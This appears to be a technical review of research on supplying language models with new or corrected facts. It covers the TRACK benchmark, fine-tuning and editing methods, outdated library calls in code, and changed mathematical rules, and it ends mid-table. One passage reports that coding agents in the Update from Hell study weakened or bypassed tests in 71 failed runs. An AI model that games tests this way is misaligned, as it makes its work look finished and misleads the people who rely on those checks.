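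Feng and colleagues conclude that giving a model correct facts can make it perform worse than giving it none, but their scores show this clearly only for methods other than plain appending. Plain appending lowered scores by at most 1.6 points, well within the margins of error. MeLLo lowered Llama-3.2 11B's score from 18.7% to 9.4% in code and Qwen-3 8B's from 68.8% to 49.5% in mathematics. Extended thinking lowered the mathematics scores of the two smaller Qwen models. MeLLo was designed for chains of encyclopedia facts, so splitting an algebra problem into sub-questions may do harm whether or not any fact conflicts with what the model has learned.

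### Questions that had no gap to fill

TRACK keeps questions even when a model already knows every fact they require, so that all models answer the same set. The open-book condition supplies no facts on those questions. GPT-4.1-mini lacked a fact in only 119 of the 500 code problems, so the other 381 could hardly show a benefit from that condition.

An appendix gives the scores without these questions. Feng and colleagues say that removing them doesn't change their conclusions, and the ranking of methods does stay much the same. For the strongest model, however, the size of the benefit changes a good deal:

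| GPT-4.1-mini | Questions with a gap | Gain from appending, all 500 | Gain, questions with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 363 | 47.9 points | 67.5 points |
| Code | 119 | 0.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Mathematics | 221 | 7.1 points | 17.1 points |

The two columns of gains differ by about as much as they would if only the questions with a gap had improved. In mathematics, 44% of the 500 questions had a gap, and the gain on those was 17.1 points. Averaged over all 500, that would be 7.5 points, close to the reported 7.1. The gain in code is uncertain because, with 119 problems, each score has a margin of error of more than eight points.

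Removing these questions changes less for the weaker models. Qwen-3 1.7B lacked a fact in 498 of the multi-hop questions, so its score hardly changes. Qwen-3 4B still gained nothing in mathematics, scoring 53.5% closed-book and 51.3% with the facts. Llama-3.2 11B went from 4.5% to 4.8% on multi-hop questions, so roughly two thirds of its passes in the main table came from questions it needed no help with.

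The smaller set, labelled "conflicting examples" in the appendix, still mixes conflicting facts with unknown ones. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) separates the two in a later pair of benchmarks. BLANK tests whether a model can acquire facts it doesn't have, and COUNTER tests whether it can overwrite facts it does have. COUNTER also measures how often the old answer resurfaces. TRACK has no such measure, so a wrong answer in its tables could be the old one, such as "Sunak", or a random guess.

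### Facts that contain the answer

Feng and colleagues don't count a case as propagation if the injected fact is itself the final answer, but the way they built the questions allows such cases. Every link in a multi-hop chain becomes a fact, including the last. If a model lacks the fact that Victoria Starmer was born in London, TRACK adds it to the prompt along with the other missing facts. A model that lacks every fact in the chain is given all of them, and it can pass by copying them in order and ending with the answer stated in the last one.

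This probably explains why a model with 1.7 billion parameters could score 83.6%. For a chain with only one or two missing links, the model would still have to combine supplied and remembered facts. The paper does not separate the two cases, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the gain came from propagation rather than copying.

The same problem occurs in mathematics. The instructions for writing facts include a solved example about subtracting 18 from 58 in base 9. Its last "fact" is that if the columns give 0 and 4, the final answer is 40 in base 9. The language model that wrote the benchmark's facts was therefore following an example that included the final answer. With the missing facts in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini got 99.3% of the final answers right on questions with a gap, up from 89.8%. Some of that gain may have come from having the answer in the prompt. The smaller models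 still gained little, which is harder to explain as rejecting the facts, since the supplied facts often only restate simple arithmetic.

Some facts may also be wrong or unnecessary. Two language models checked a sample and on average judged 94.3% of the facts correct and 88.0% necessary. If 5.7% of facts were wrong and the errors were independent, about one in five questions with four facts would contain an error. But the two models also make mistakes when judging, and appending could hardly have produced more than 90% correct answers on multi-hop questions if errors were that common in those questions.

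### Pooling the facts for many questions

In an experiment, researchers can supply exactly the facts each question requires, but a developer rarely knows which facts a model will need. Even models that can search the web often don't search. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, tested eight such models on recent deaths. When asked whether a person was alive, nearly every model set to high effort was right at least 96.5% of the time. When asked for, say, experts who might write a foreword, the models recommended people who had died, and accuracy was a median of 27.5 percentage points lower.

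Feng and colleagues made their test more realistic by pooling the missing facts for 10, 100 or 500 questions and supplying the whole pool with each question. (They describe these sizes on their website as numbers of facts, but define them in the paper as numbers of questions.) The table gives holistic pass on multi-hop questions.

| Model and method | 1 question | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
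| Qwen-3 1.7B, appended | 83.6 | 59.3 | 46.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B, appended | 80.5 | 75.5 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B, appended | 77.7 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B, appended with thinking | 73.6 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 11.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B, MeLLo | 10.6 | 11.5 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, appended | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| o4-mini, appended with thinking | 79.6 | 80.3 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The smallest Qwen model lost almost three quarters of its score, while GPT-4.1-mini was unaffected. The models could copy the chain of facts when given only one question's facts, but had to find it first when given a pool. At four facts per question and about twelve tokens per fact, the largest pool would be at most about 25,000 tokens, which current models handle routinely.

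Each pool contained only the facts that the tested model lacked, so the pools were not equally hard for all models. GPT-4.1-mini lacked facts for fewer questions (363 versus 498), so it had less text to search. This difference seems too small to explain a gap of nearly 50 points at the largest size, but it makes the comparison less even.

*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), which included GPT models in its tests, also found that multi-hop accuracy was fairly stable with a small number of injected edits but dropped considerably with a large number. GPT-4.1-mini's steadiness in TRACK therefore may not hold for other GPT models or other ways of injecting facts.

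MeLLo did better with a larger pool of facts, and its score with Qwen-3 4B rose from 7.9% to 26.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that explicit retrieval handles irrelevant facts better. That could explain steady scores but not rising ones, and *MQuAKE* found that MeLLo's search got worse as its store of facts grew. Even at its best, MeLLo did much worse than putting all the facts in the prompt, where Qwen-3 4B still scored 58.8%. For a few thousand short corrections, searching may therefore be unnecessary if the model can read them all, although it must process the longer prompt for every question.

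In code and mathematics, pooling made little difference to the benefit of appending facts, mostly because that benefit was already small. However, GPT-4.1-mini's gain in mathematics shrank. It scored 79.3% with no appended facts, 86.4% with only its own facts and 81.7% with the largest pool.

### Ignored facts and faulty reasoning

Feng and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to reasoning that either leaves out or contradicts a required fact, or includes all the required facts but still reaches a wrong answer.

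With appended facts, Llama-3.2 11B answered 34.0% of multi-hop questions correctly (answer pass), but only 13.2% of its replies entailed every fact (entailment), so some of the correct answers may have been coincidences. Models failed to use some of the supplied facts and also some facts they had stated correctly during probing.

The second problem appears when a reply passes on entailment but gives the wrong answer. The gap is largest in code, where 77.0% of o4-mini's programs used all the functions correctly, but only 40.6% of all its programs both did this and gave the right answer. Feng and colleagues interpret this as flawed reasoning after successful use of the facts.

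Knowledge conflict is an unlikely cause of that gap, because supplying the facts barely changed it. GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.9% on entailment and 35.9% on holistic pass in the closed-book condition, and 72.7% and 36.8% with the facts appended, a gap of about 36 points both times. A program can call every function properly and still sort a list in the wrong order, and supplying the function's description won't prevent that. So the code scores mostly reflect how hard the programming tasks are. On multi-hop questions, where little else can go wrong, the gap for Qwen-3 4B was only about two points.

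A conflicting fact can disrupt a model's plan for answering a question. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 300 MQuAKE questions. They recorded the sequence of relations in the model's reasoning, such as "prime minister of", "spouse of" and "born in", before and after an edit. The edit should change the names in the reasoning but not the relations.

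Accuracy fell considerably after edits with MEMIT, MeLLo and two newer methods that edit through the prompt. The similarity between the old and new sequences never exceeded 0.65, where 1 would mean no change. In some cases the model stopped following the chain and tried to resolve the contradiction instead.

Their remedy is to have the model write the plan before it sees any new fact, with blanks for the names:

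1. The UK prime minister is [blank 1].
2. The spouse of [blank 1] is [blank 2].
3. [Blank 2] was born in [answer].

A program then fills each blank from the store if it finds a relevant edit, and otherwise has the model fill it from memory. With this method, accuracy fell only slightly after editing. The comparison may overstate the damage done by the other methods, because MQuAKE's edits are often invented and can lead the chain to people the model knows less about. But this method addresses a failure that can't be identified from TRACK's scores, because a reply fails on entailment whether it abandons its plan or ignores the correction.

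### Why fine-tuning scored so low

Qwen-3 8B scored 10.3% on multi-hop questions before fine-tuning and 10.4% after. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning can't teach usable facts, because the researchers gave fine-tuning little chance to work.

The training text stated each missing fact in one plain sentence, which the model read four times. The stronger methods described earlier use many rewordings, questions or documents for each fact. The test also asked for the facts in a different form, as parts of a long question, and Jang and colleagues found that models recall a new fact mainly when the request resembles the training text.

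The LoRA matrices were also only in the attention layers, and Kaplan and colleagues' model learned almost nothing new when they trained only those layers. TRACK reports no test of whether the fine-tuned models could complete the sentences they were trained on, so the models may have scored low because they never learned the facts rather than because they failed to reason from them.

The results for larger pools suggest that the amount of training mattered:

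| Fine-tuned model, multi-hop | Closed-book | 1 question | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 7.7 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 4.1 |

Qwen-3 8B nearly doubled its score after training on the facts for 100 questions, but training on the facts for 500 left it below its original score. Qwen-3 4B dropped to zero on multi-hop questions, and it also scored zero on code after training on the facts for 500 coding problems. It had solved about a quarter of the coding problems before training, so conflict with a few facts can't be the whole explanation. The training probably damaged the model's ability to give a usable reply.

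Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, point to a likely cause. When they used LoRA to inject facts, smaller sets generally needed a higher learning rate, probably because training took fewer steps and each step had to be larger. Settings tuned for 16 facts worked less well for other numbers of facts. TRACK used the same learning rate and four passes for every pool, which would leave the model undertrained on one question's facts and could easily overtrain it on the facts for 500 questions.

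### The scores for extended thinking

Feng and colleagues report that extended thinking improved o4-mini's results only slightly and made the Qwen models worse. Neither comparison isolates the effect of thinking. GPT-4.1-mini has no thinking mode, so the researchers used o4-mini as its thinking version because the two seem to have the same knowledge. But the two models were trained separately, so the difference between 70.8% and 79.6% on multi-hop questions could come from other parts of their training. The tables also give no closed-book score with thinking for any model, so they don't show how much the supplied facts helped when a model was thinking.

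For the Qwen models, answers and entailment moved in different directions. Each cell gives the score for plain appending, then the score with thinking:

| Model | Mathematics, answers | Mathematics, entailment | Multi-hop, answers | Multi-hop, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 57.6 → 75.6 | 66.8 → 19.3 | 90.9 → 51.2 | 87.2 → 6.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 74.2 → 87.5 | 72.9 → 43.8 | 94.1 → 63.4 | 82.6 → 47.6 |
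| Qwen-3 8B | 87.0 → 82.2 | 71.8 → 81.7 | 91.6 → 93.7 | 78.9 → 74.3 |

In mathematics, thinking helped the two smaller models find the answer much more often, but the smallest model's holistic pass rate fell from 49.2% to 7.1%. A model that reasoned worse would be unlikely to raise its share of correct answers by 18 points. The simplest explanation is that the judge read only the short reply after the thinking. If a model works through the problem in its thinking and then writes only "The answer is 29 cents", the reply entails almost none of the steps. The paper describes the judged text as the model's reasoning steps and final answer, so it is unclear whether that text included the thinking. The models may also have solved some problems by a different valid method, which would fail the entailment check.

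On multi-hop questions, the smaller models lost correct answers too, so the choice of text can't fully explain the losses. The models may have used up their limit of 8,192 tokens before answering, or they may have reasoned their way into rejecting the new facts. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes such rejection in models trained on new facts. Some answered correctly without written reasoning, but when they reasoned step by step, they recalled the new fact, called it "fictional" and returned to the old answer. Llama 3.1 was less affected, apparently because its reasoning was shorter. Many of that paper's new facts were absurd, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan, whereas TRACK's facts are true and mostly plausible.

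When given only the facts it needed, Qwen-3 8B answered about as well with thinking as without it. Its holistic pass fell to 11.2% with the largest pool of facts. TRACK reports only holistic pass for the pools, so answer accuracy may have fallen less.

### The unexplained Llama result

In TRACK, no Llama model gained more than two points from appended facts on multi-hop questions. The 1B version of Llama-3.2, for example, went from 6.1% to 7.6% on answers alone. The paper doesn't explain these small gains, which are surprising because in Tang and colleagues' tests, having the right passages in the prompt raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on multi-hop questions by almost 50 points.

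The largest pool had almost no effect on the Llama models either. Llama-3.2 11B scored 13.1% with the facts for one question and 14.2% with the facts for 500. A small model would normally do at least somewhat worse after reading thousands of extra words. A fault in the set-up, such as a formatting problem, may have kept the facts from reaching the model, or the solved example in the prompt may have led these models to answer from memory. Printing the exact prompt and asking the model to repeat one of the supplied facts would distinguish between these explanations.

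*Knowledge Fusion via Bidirectional Information Aggregation* (2025) reports a similar failure. With new facts in its prompt, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer for only 0.55% of the edits in CounterFact. The new facts were false, and the keyword search that selected them may have supplied the wrong ones. The result does not prove that Llama models resist corrections in general, particularly since Llama 4 Maverick accepted most single-sentence contradictions in Jeripity Venkata's experiment.

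### Comparisons by other researchers

There appears to be no published replication of TRACK. In the closest independent comparison, by Yang and colleagues, text in the prompt also helped much more than fine-tuning on plain text. But the facts in that study were new to the models and didn't conflict with what the models had learned. Both studies also applied LoRA only to the attention layers, so their agreement on fine-tuning may partly reflect this shared weakness.

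Pohl and colleagues compared facts in the prompt, retrieval, LoRA and MEMIT on the same MQuAKE questions, injecting 16 facts at a time into GPT-J, a model from 2021. They found that the scoring method could change the ranking:

| Method | Correct answer appears in the generated text | Words of the answer that the model ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| No new facts | 5.0 | 20.4 |
| Facts in the prompt | 19.8 | 34.5 |
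| Retrieval | 21.3 | 33.0 |
| LoRA | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| MEMIT | 15.3 | 21.1 |

LoRA scored below MEMIT on the first measure and well above it on the second. The order of retrieval and plain prompting also reversed between the measures, though the differences were small. Both put facts in the prompt, and both beat LoRA and MEMIT, which change the model's weights, on both measures. In TRACK, prompting also beat fine-tuning, but the Qwen models did far worse with MeLLo's retrieval than with the facts in the prompt. Pohl and colleagues' retrieval searched with the question and added the four nearest facts, without sub-questions, so MeLLo's many steps, rather than retrieval itself, may explain the poor results in TRACK.

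## Code: when a library has changed

Most programs call functions from libraries, which are collections of code that other people maintain. The maintainers add, change and remove functions with each release, so a language model that learned a library from older programs may write calls that no longer work.

Correcting a model about a function differs from correcting it about a prime minister. The old call appears in many programs that stay online after the library changes, so even newer models learn it. The new call also has to be exact. "Starmer" and "Keir Starmer" are both acceptable answers, but one wrong letter in a function's name stops a program. But a tester can check the new call by running the program.

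### One changed function

In April 2023, version 2.0 of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, removed `append`, a function programmers had used to add a row to a table. They now use `concat`, which joins a list of tables. Suppose a user describes this change in a prompt and asks the model to add `row`, a set of labelled values, to the table `df`.

| What the model writes | Result in pandas 2 |
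|---|---|
| `df.append(row, ignore_index=True)` | Error: `append` no longer exists |
| `pd.concat(df, row)` | Error: the tables have to be in a list |
| `pd.concat([df, row])` | Error: `row` is not a table yet |
| `pd.concat([df, pd.DataFrame([row])])` | Runs, but numbers the new row 0, like the first row |
| `pd.concat([df, pd.DataFrame([row])], ignore_index=True)` | Runs and numbers the rows correctly |

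Only the first line does not apply the correction. The next two use the new function as if it worked like the old one. The fourth runs without an error but may cause problems later.

### Describing the change in the prompt

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 models on 270 real changes to Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and pandas. In 45 cases, the library had removed a function or deprecated it (advised against using it, usually before removing it) and recommended a replacement. Another 128 changes modified an existing function, often by changing a single parameter (an input to the function), and 97 added a new function. The libraries released these changes after December 2023, and the models' training data ended before then.

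Each prompt asked for a short program that used the updated function. It contained either a brief description of the change or the description plus the function's documentation, which lists its parameters and gives examples. The researchers measured two rates:

adoption rate = programs that use the update at least partly / all programs

executable rate = programs that use the update and run / programs that use the update at least partly

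The researchers used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each program used the update, then ran the programs that did with the library version that introduced the change. The second rate excludes the other programs because a program can ignore the update and still run by calling another function.

| Prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Used the update and ran, out of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
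| Short description | 74.64% | 42.55% | about 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | about 58% |

The last column comes from the paper's counts of programs. It differs slightly from the product of the two rates because the published averages give the three types of change equal weight.

The next table shows how the models did on each type of change when they had the documentation. In the last column, they also had instructions in the prompt to reason step by step and check their work.

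| Type of change | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Executable rate with reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated function | 94.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| Modified function | 87.1% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
| New function | 96.7% | 63.7% | 74.8% |

Modified functions were the hardest. When a library deprecates a function, the model has to switch to another name, and it has often seen the replacement in training. The model doesn't know a new function, but it has no old usage to displace. A modified function keeps its name, which the model associates with a call it has seen many times, and the correct call may differ by only one parameter. In 43.4% of the cases where models failed to adopt a modification, they used the right function but left out the changed parameter.

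Larger models adopted more updates, but their executable rates didn't always rise. On modified functions, DeepSeek-Coder's executable rate was 63.0% with 1.3 billion parameters, 73.3% with 6.7 billion and 68.1% with 33 billion. The largest model still produced the most programs that used the update and ran, because it adopted more updates. The counts were 58, 77 and 79 out of 128, in order of model size.

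### What self-checking fixed

In the self-check, the model had to reread its program, confirm that it used the right function with the required parameters, and rewrite it if it didn't. The model could not run the program. Ashik and colleagues report that reasoning and self-checking together improved the executable rate by 11.33%. This is a relative gain, since the average rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, from 66.4% to about 73.9%. Reasoning alone accounted for only about 1.5 of those points.

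A few models also produced much of the gain, so developers using other models should expect less. On new functions, nearly 90% of the gain came from the four DeepSeek-R1 models. On modified functions, almost half came from CodeLlama-13B, whose executable rate had oddly dropped from 41.9% to 14.3% when the researchers added the documentation, then rose to 64.2% with the self-check.

Even with this prompt, 195 programs did not adopt the update, and 781 adopted it but did not run. Among the 195, the most common error was leaving out the update entirely (42.1%). Another 16.4% used only the old function, and 12.3% mixed old and new. In one case, GPT-4o mini was asked to use NumPy's new function `unique_values`, but it called the older `unique` and used the new name for a variable.

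Of the programs that adopted the update but did not run, 26.6% had wrong parameters and 16% relied on behavior the function doesn't have. One program used the name "genz-malek" for a SciPy rule that is spelled "genz-malik". Nearly half of the 781 failures were unrelated to the update and were mostly ordinary syntax errors.

About 32 of the 2,970 programs that the models wrote with this prompt therefore used only the old function. Training on the old version probably also explains some of the missing parameters, but most failures came after the model had adopted the change. These models are all old, and newer ones should make fewer syntax errors.

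### Which parts of the documentation help

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, tested which parts of the documentation models need. They collected functions that had appeared or changed since December 2023 and wrote tasks for them. For each model, they kept only the tasks it failed all three times without documentation. In TRACK, by contrast, most of the code problems given to GPT-4.1-mini involved no missing facts.

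The main tests used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,670 tasks. A program passed if it ran and called the intended function in the same way as a reference solution. The tests did not check the program's final output.

| Documentation in the prompt | Passed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Function's name | 20.4% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Function's source code | 50.0% |
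| Examples | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

Examples helped most because they show both which function to call and how to call it. The explanation alone helped little, and only 14% of the programs written from it contained a call to the right function.

The comparison somewhat favours examples, because the researchers generated the tasks from the same documentation the examples came from. When they used newly written examples instead, the score with examples alone fell by 6.9 points but stayed well above the score with the name and parameters.

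The parameter list helps more with changed functions than with new ones. Adding it to the original examples raised the score by 10.2 points on changed functions and by 0.7 on new ones. On changed functions, giving only the name and parameters scored 8 points higher than giving only the newly written examples. An example may leave out the parameter that changed, so a developer documenting an update should state what is different as well as show a working call.

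With all the documentation, the model passed 74.8% of tasks on changed functions and 70.6% on new ones, the reverse of what Ashik and colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues designed theirs to require the changed feature, and some descriptions warned that code for the old version would fail. In Ashik and colleagues' study, the models chose what to demonstrate, so they could more easily leave out the change.

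### When a search has to find the documentation

These scores come from tests that supplied the right documentation. When a search program instead selected five passages from the documentation of many functions, the score with everything included fell from 71.4% to 51.0%.

About two thirds of this loss came from tasks where the search missed the function, and the model passed only 1.9% of those. The other third came from tasks where the search found the function but the model did worse than with the full documentation, scoring 65.3% instead of 74.7%. The retrieved passages may have left out some of the documentation, or the other functions in them may have lowered the model's score.

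A better search would probably reduce the loss. The search program used a small model that read only the beginning of long passages, and it split documentation at fixed lengths, which could separate a function's parameters from its examples.

### Fine-tuning on other functions

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on tasks for some functions and tested it on others. They trained one version on tasks and solutions alone. They trained another with RAFT, which includes documentation in the training prompts, some of it for irrelevant functions. They also tried several weight-editing methods.

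| Method | No documentation | Full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuned on tasks and solutions | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned with RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |
| Edited with MEMIT | 1.7% | 72.1% |

Fine-tuning helped with unseen functions almost only when the prompt contained their documentation. The low scores without it are expected, since a model can't learn one function's name by training on another. The models did learn to use documentation better, and this skill carried over to unseen functions. In 6.9% of tasks, the original model wrote its own version of the function instead of calling it, compared with 0.3% for each fine-tuned model.

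Another experiment tested whether a model can learn a function well enough to use it without documentation. The researchers trained the model on two tasks for each function and tested it on a third. After the usual amount of training, the model passed 1.9% of the new tasks. After much heavier training, it passed 97.4% of the tasks it had trained on but only 19.5% of the new ones. The original model passed 65.6% of the new tasks with the documentation in its prompt.

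Two tasks per function provide very little variety. The document-based methods that worked well for encyclopedia facts used many more restatements and examples, and this study did not test them on code.

### Rewarding a model for applying an update

*ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to follow their prompt when it describes a library change. The training set had about 2,000 examples, each containing an old program, a description of a real update and the corrected program. The model was given the old program and the description and had to write the corrected version.

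They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score, called a reward, for each. Their main algorithm, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each problem. It then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The reward for the code is:

reward = −2, if the program has a syntax error

reward = 3.5 × similarity − 1.5, otherwise

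Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer edits are needed to turn the answer into the corrected program. A perfect copy scores 2.0, and an answer with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1.3. The model also gains one point if it puts its reasoning and code in the required format and loses one if it doesn't.

Nobody runs the program during training, so a different but valid correction can lose points. An unchanged program can also score well if the update affects only one line. GRPO can still learn in that case because it compares answers with each other, and the corrected program scores slightly higher than the unchanged one.

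Rewarding only exact matches with the corrected program raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's test score by 1.1 points, compared with 7.4 points for the similarity reward. If none of the eight answers matches exactly and all have valid syntax, they receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

The test was CodeUpdateArena, a set of 670 programming tasks based on invented changes to 54 functions in seven Python packages. The prompt describes the change, and the model has to write a program that uses it. The table also gives scores on HumanEval+, a test of general programming. DAPO is a modified version of GRPO.

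| Model and training | CodeUpdateArena | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| ReCode with GRPO | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| ReCode with DAPO | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, untrained | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.4% | 64.0% |
| ReCode with GRPO | 63.6% | 67.7% |
| ReCode with DAPO | 63.6% | 68.9% |

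ReCode brought the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to about the level of two 32-billion-parameter models that had not been trained this way, which scored 75.7% and 78.2%. It also harmed the model's general programming ability much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

Supervised fine-tuning did better in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where it raised the score with documentation by 11.5 points. Their training and test tasks had the same form, while Wu and colleagues trained models to correct old programs and tested them on writing new ones. Reinforcement learning may therefore matter most when the training differs from how the model will be used.

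Because the updates are invented, no model has seen them in training, but the test is also less realistic. One task adds a `reverse` parameter to NumPy's `argsort` function, which doesn't have one. A high score therefore shows that a model follows its prompt, whether or not the prompt is true.

### Editing the weights to remove deprecated calls

A model trained with ReCode still needs each update in its prompt. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead changed the weights so that models would write the new call without the update in the prompt. They tested ten methods on three small models, using programs that each model had completed with a deprecated function every time. For example, models used `torch.svd` where PyTorch now recommends `torch.linalg.svd`.

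For two of the models, including Qwen2.5-Coder, the libraries had deprecated all these functions before the training data ended. These models had probably been trained on both calls and tended to generate the old one, so the edits may have changed that tendency more than they added a new fact.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The first three columns show how often the completed line contained the new function. The last column shows how often the model left calls to unrelated functions unchanged.

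| Method | Edited program | Same program, reworded | Different program | Unrelated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| MEMIT | 6.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| Replacing the name afterwards | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

MEMIT looks for a fact about a clear subject, such as the UK prime minister, but the lines of code before a function call have no such subject. AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that trains the most important matrices more heavily, taught the new call but changed half the unrelated calls. The researchers' method, AdaLoRA-L, reduces this damage by leaving alone the layers that matter for all functions and training only those that matter most for the function in question.

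The last row shows a simple alternative that leaves the weights unchanged. A program checks the model's output against a list of deprecated functions, replaces any it finds and has the model finish the line again. On different programs, this worked better than editing, although it took about twice as long and needs a list of replacements.

The edits taught the new name much better than they taught how to use it. Lin and colleagues argue that editing has an advantage when a call's parameters matter, because the edited model more often wrote the whole line correctly. On the edited program, AdaLoRA-L did so 63.9% of the time, compared with 22.8% for replacement, but it had been trained to write that line. On different programs, the edited model got the whole line right 21.4% of the time and replacement 22.8%. Replacement was also ahead for the other two models.

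### Agents that can read documentation and run tests

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code repeatedly until the model judges the task finished. The agent can look up a function or correct a call after an error, but something has to trigger these steps.

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) point out in *LibEvoBench* that a function call written for an old version of a library often still runs in the new one, so the model has no reason to check whether anything has changed. They tested models without tools on many versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones.

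Stating the library's version in the prompt did not help. Adding documentation raised scores by 10 to 20 points, but this is weak evidence about outdated knowledge. The researchers had removed the function's name from the documentation, so much of the gain may have come from telling the model what the missing line was supposed to do.

*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 203 real upgrades from public software projects. In each, a new library version had broken the project and a human had repaired it. Agents had an hour to install the new version and repair the project. They could read documentation and run tests, but could not see the human's repair or the final tests.

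The best agent, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 49.3% of the upgrades, compared with 43.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The upgrades were unusually difficult because the researchers excluded any that worked without repairs. Newer models would probably do better, but the researchers used one, GPT-6 Astra, only to help classify the failures.

Agents rarely relied on documentation. GPT-5.5 consulted it in 18 of 203 runs in Copilot CLI and 97 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but completed almost the same number of upgrades in each (100 and 99). Agents using GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 more often read the library's installed code (151 to 180 runs) and ran tests or builds (161 to 193). The installed code shows exactly which functions and parameters exist, so it can replace much of the documentation.

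The most common problem, in 36.5% of failed runs, was an incomplete repair. In one project, a library had changed its identification numbers from the integer type `int` to `int64`. Whether run in Copilot CLI or Codex, GPT-5.5 updated part of the project but left a function that converted the numbers back to `int`. The agent had found the new fact but used it only in some places, which resembles the propagation failures on multi-hop questions.

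In 31.5% of failed runs, the repaired program ran but gave wrong results. For example, one database library now reports an error when a program adds 1 to the largest number it can store. No function was renamed, so an agent could find this change only by reading about it or testing that case. Agents also weakened or bypassed tests in 71 of the 1,262 failed runs, so a passing test is weak evidence if the agent could edit it.

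Models also struggle when they have complete written instructions. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), agents had to turn one version of a Python package into the next from a detailed specification, without web search. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 60.8% of the tests for the new behaviour.

Luo and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 a short set of instructions to read the migration guide, update the affected code throughout the project and test the result. Completed upgrades rose from 100 to about 115 in Copilot CLI (15.0%) and from 99 to about 105 in Codex (6.1%). The instructions changed several behaviors at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading the guide.

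## Mathematics: when a rule or a step contradicts the model

Proven theorems stay true, so a new mathematical fact rarely replaces an outdated one, as news of a new prime minister does. It may instead correct a step that the model gets wrong, supply a theorem or definition that is new to the model, or change a rule for one problem.

| What the user supplies | Example | Does it contradict the model? |
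|---|---|---|
| A correction to a step | 7 + 5 is 13 in base 9, not 12 | Only if the model holds the wrong result |
| An unfamiliar theorem or definition | The "addiplication" of x and y is (x + y) × y | Usually not, since there is no stored answer |
| A changed rule | Let the area of a rectangle be its length plus its width | Yes, if the model knows the ordinary rule |

A changed rule is sure to cause a knowledge conflict, but a wrong step may not, because it may be a slip that the model would not repeat. Repeating the question, as TRACK does in its probing stage, helps to distinguish a slip from an error the model makes consistently. TRACK's mathematics facts mostly concern single steps, while *New News* tested invented definitions such as "addiplication".

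Changed rules also occur outside research. Some bond contracts, for example, calculate interest as if every year had 360 days.

### Adding in base 9

One way to change a rule is to change the number base. In base 9, the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens, and the digits run from 0 to 8. The table shows how to add 27 + 15 in base 9 and what happens if a model still carries at ten.

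| Step | Base 9 | Base-10 habit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 makes twelve | One nine and three: write 3, carry 1 | One ten and two: write 2, carry 1 |
| 2 + 1, plus the carried 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer | 43 | 42 |

Converting to base 10 confirms the result. The two numbers are 25 and 14, which add up to 39, or four nines and three. A model that answers 42 may have learned the rules of base 9 correctly and still follow the more familiar base-10 procedure.

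Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested this on an early version of GPT-4. They gave it 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases and told it to think step by step. To check that it understood each base, they also asked it which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Base | Next number | Addition | Addition after 16 worked examples |
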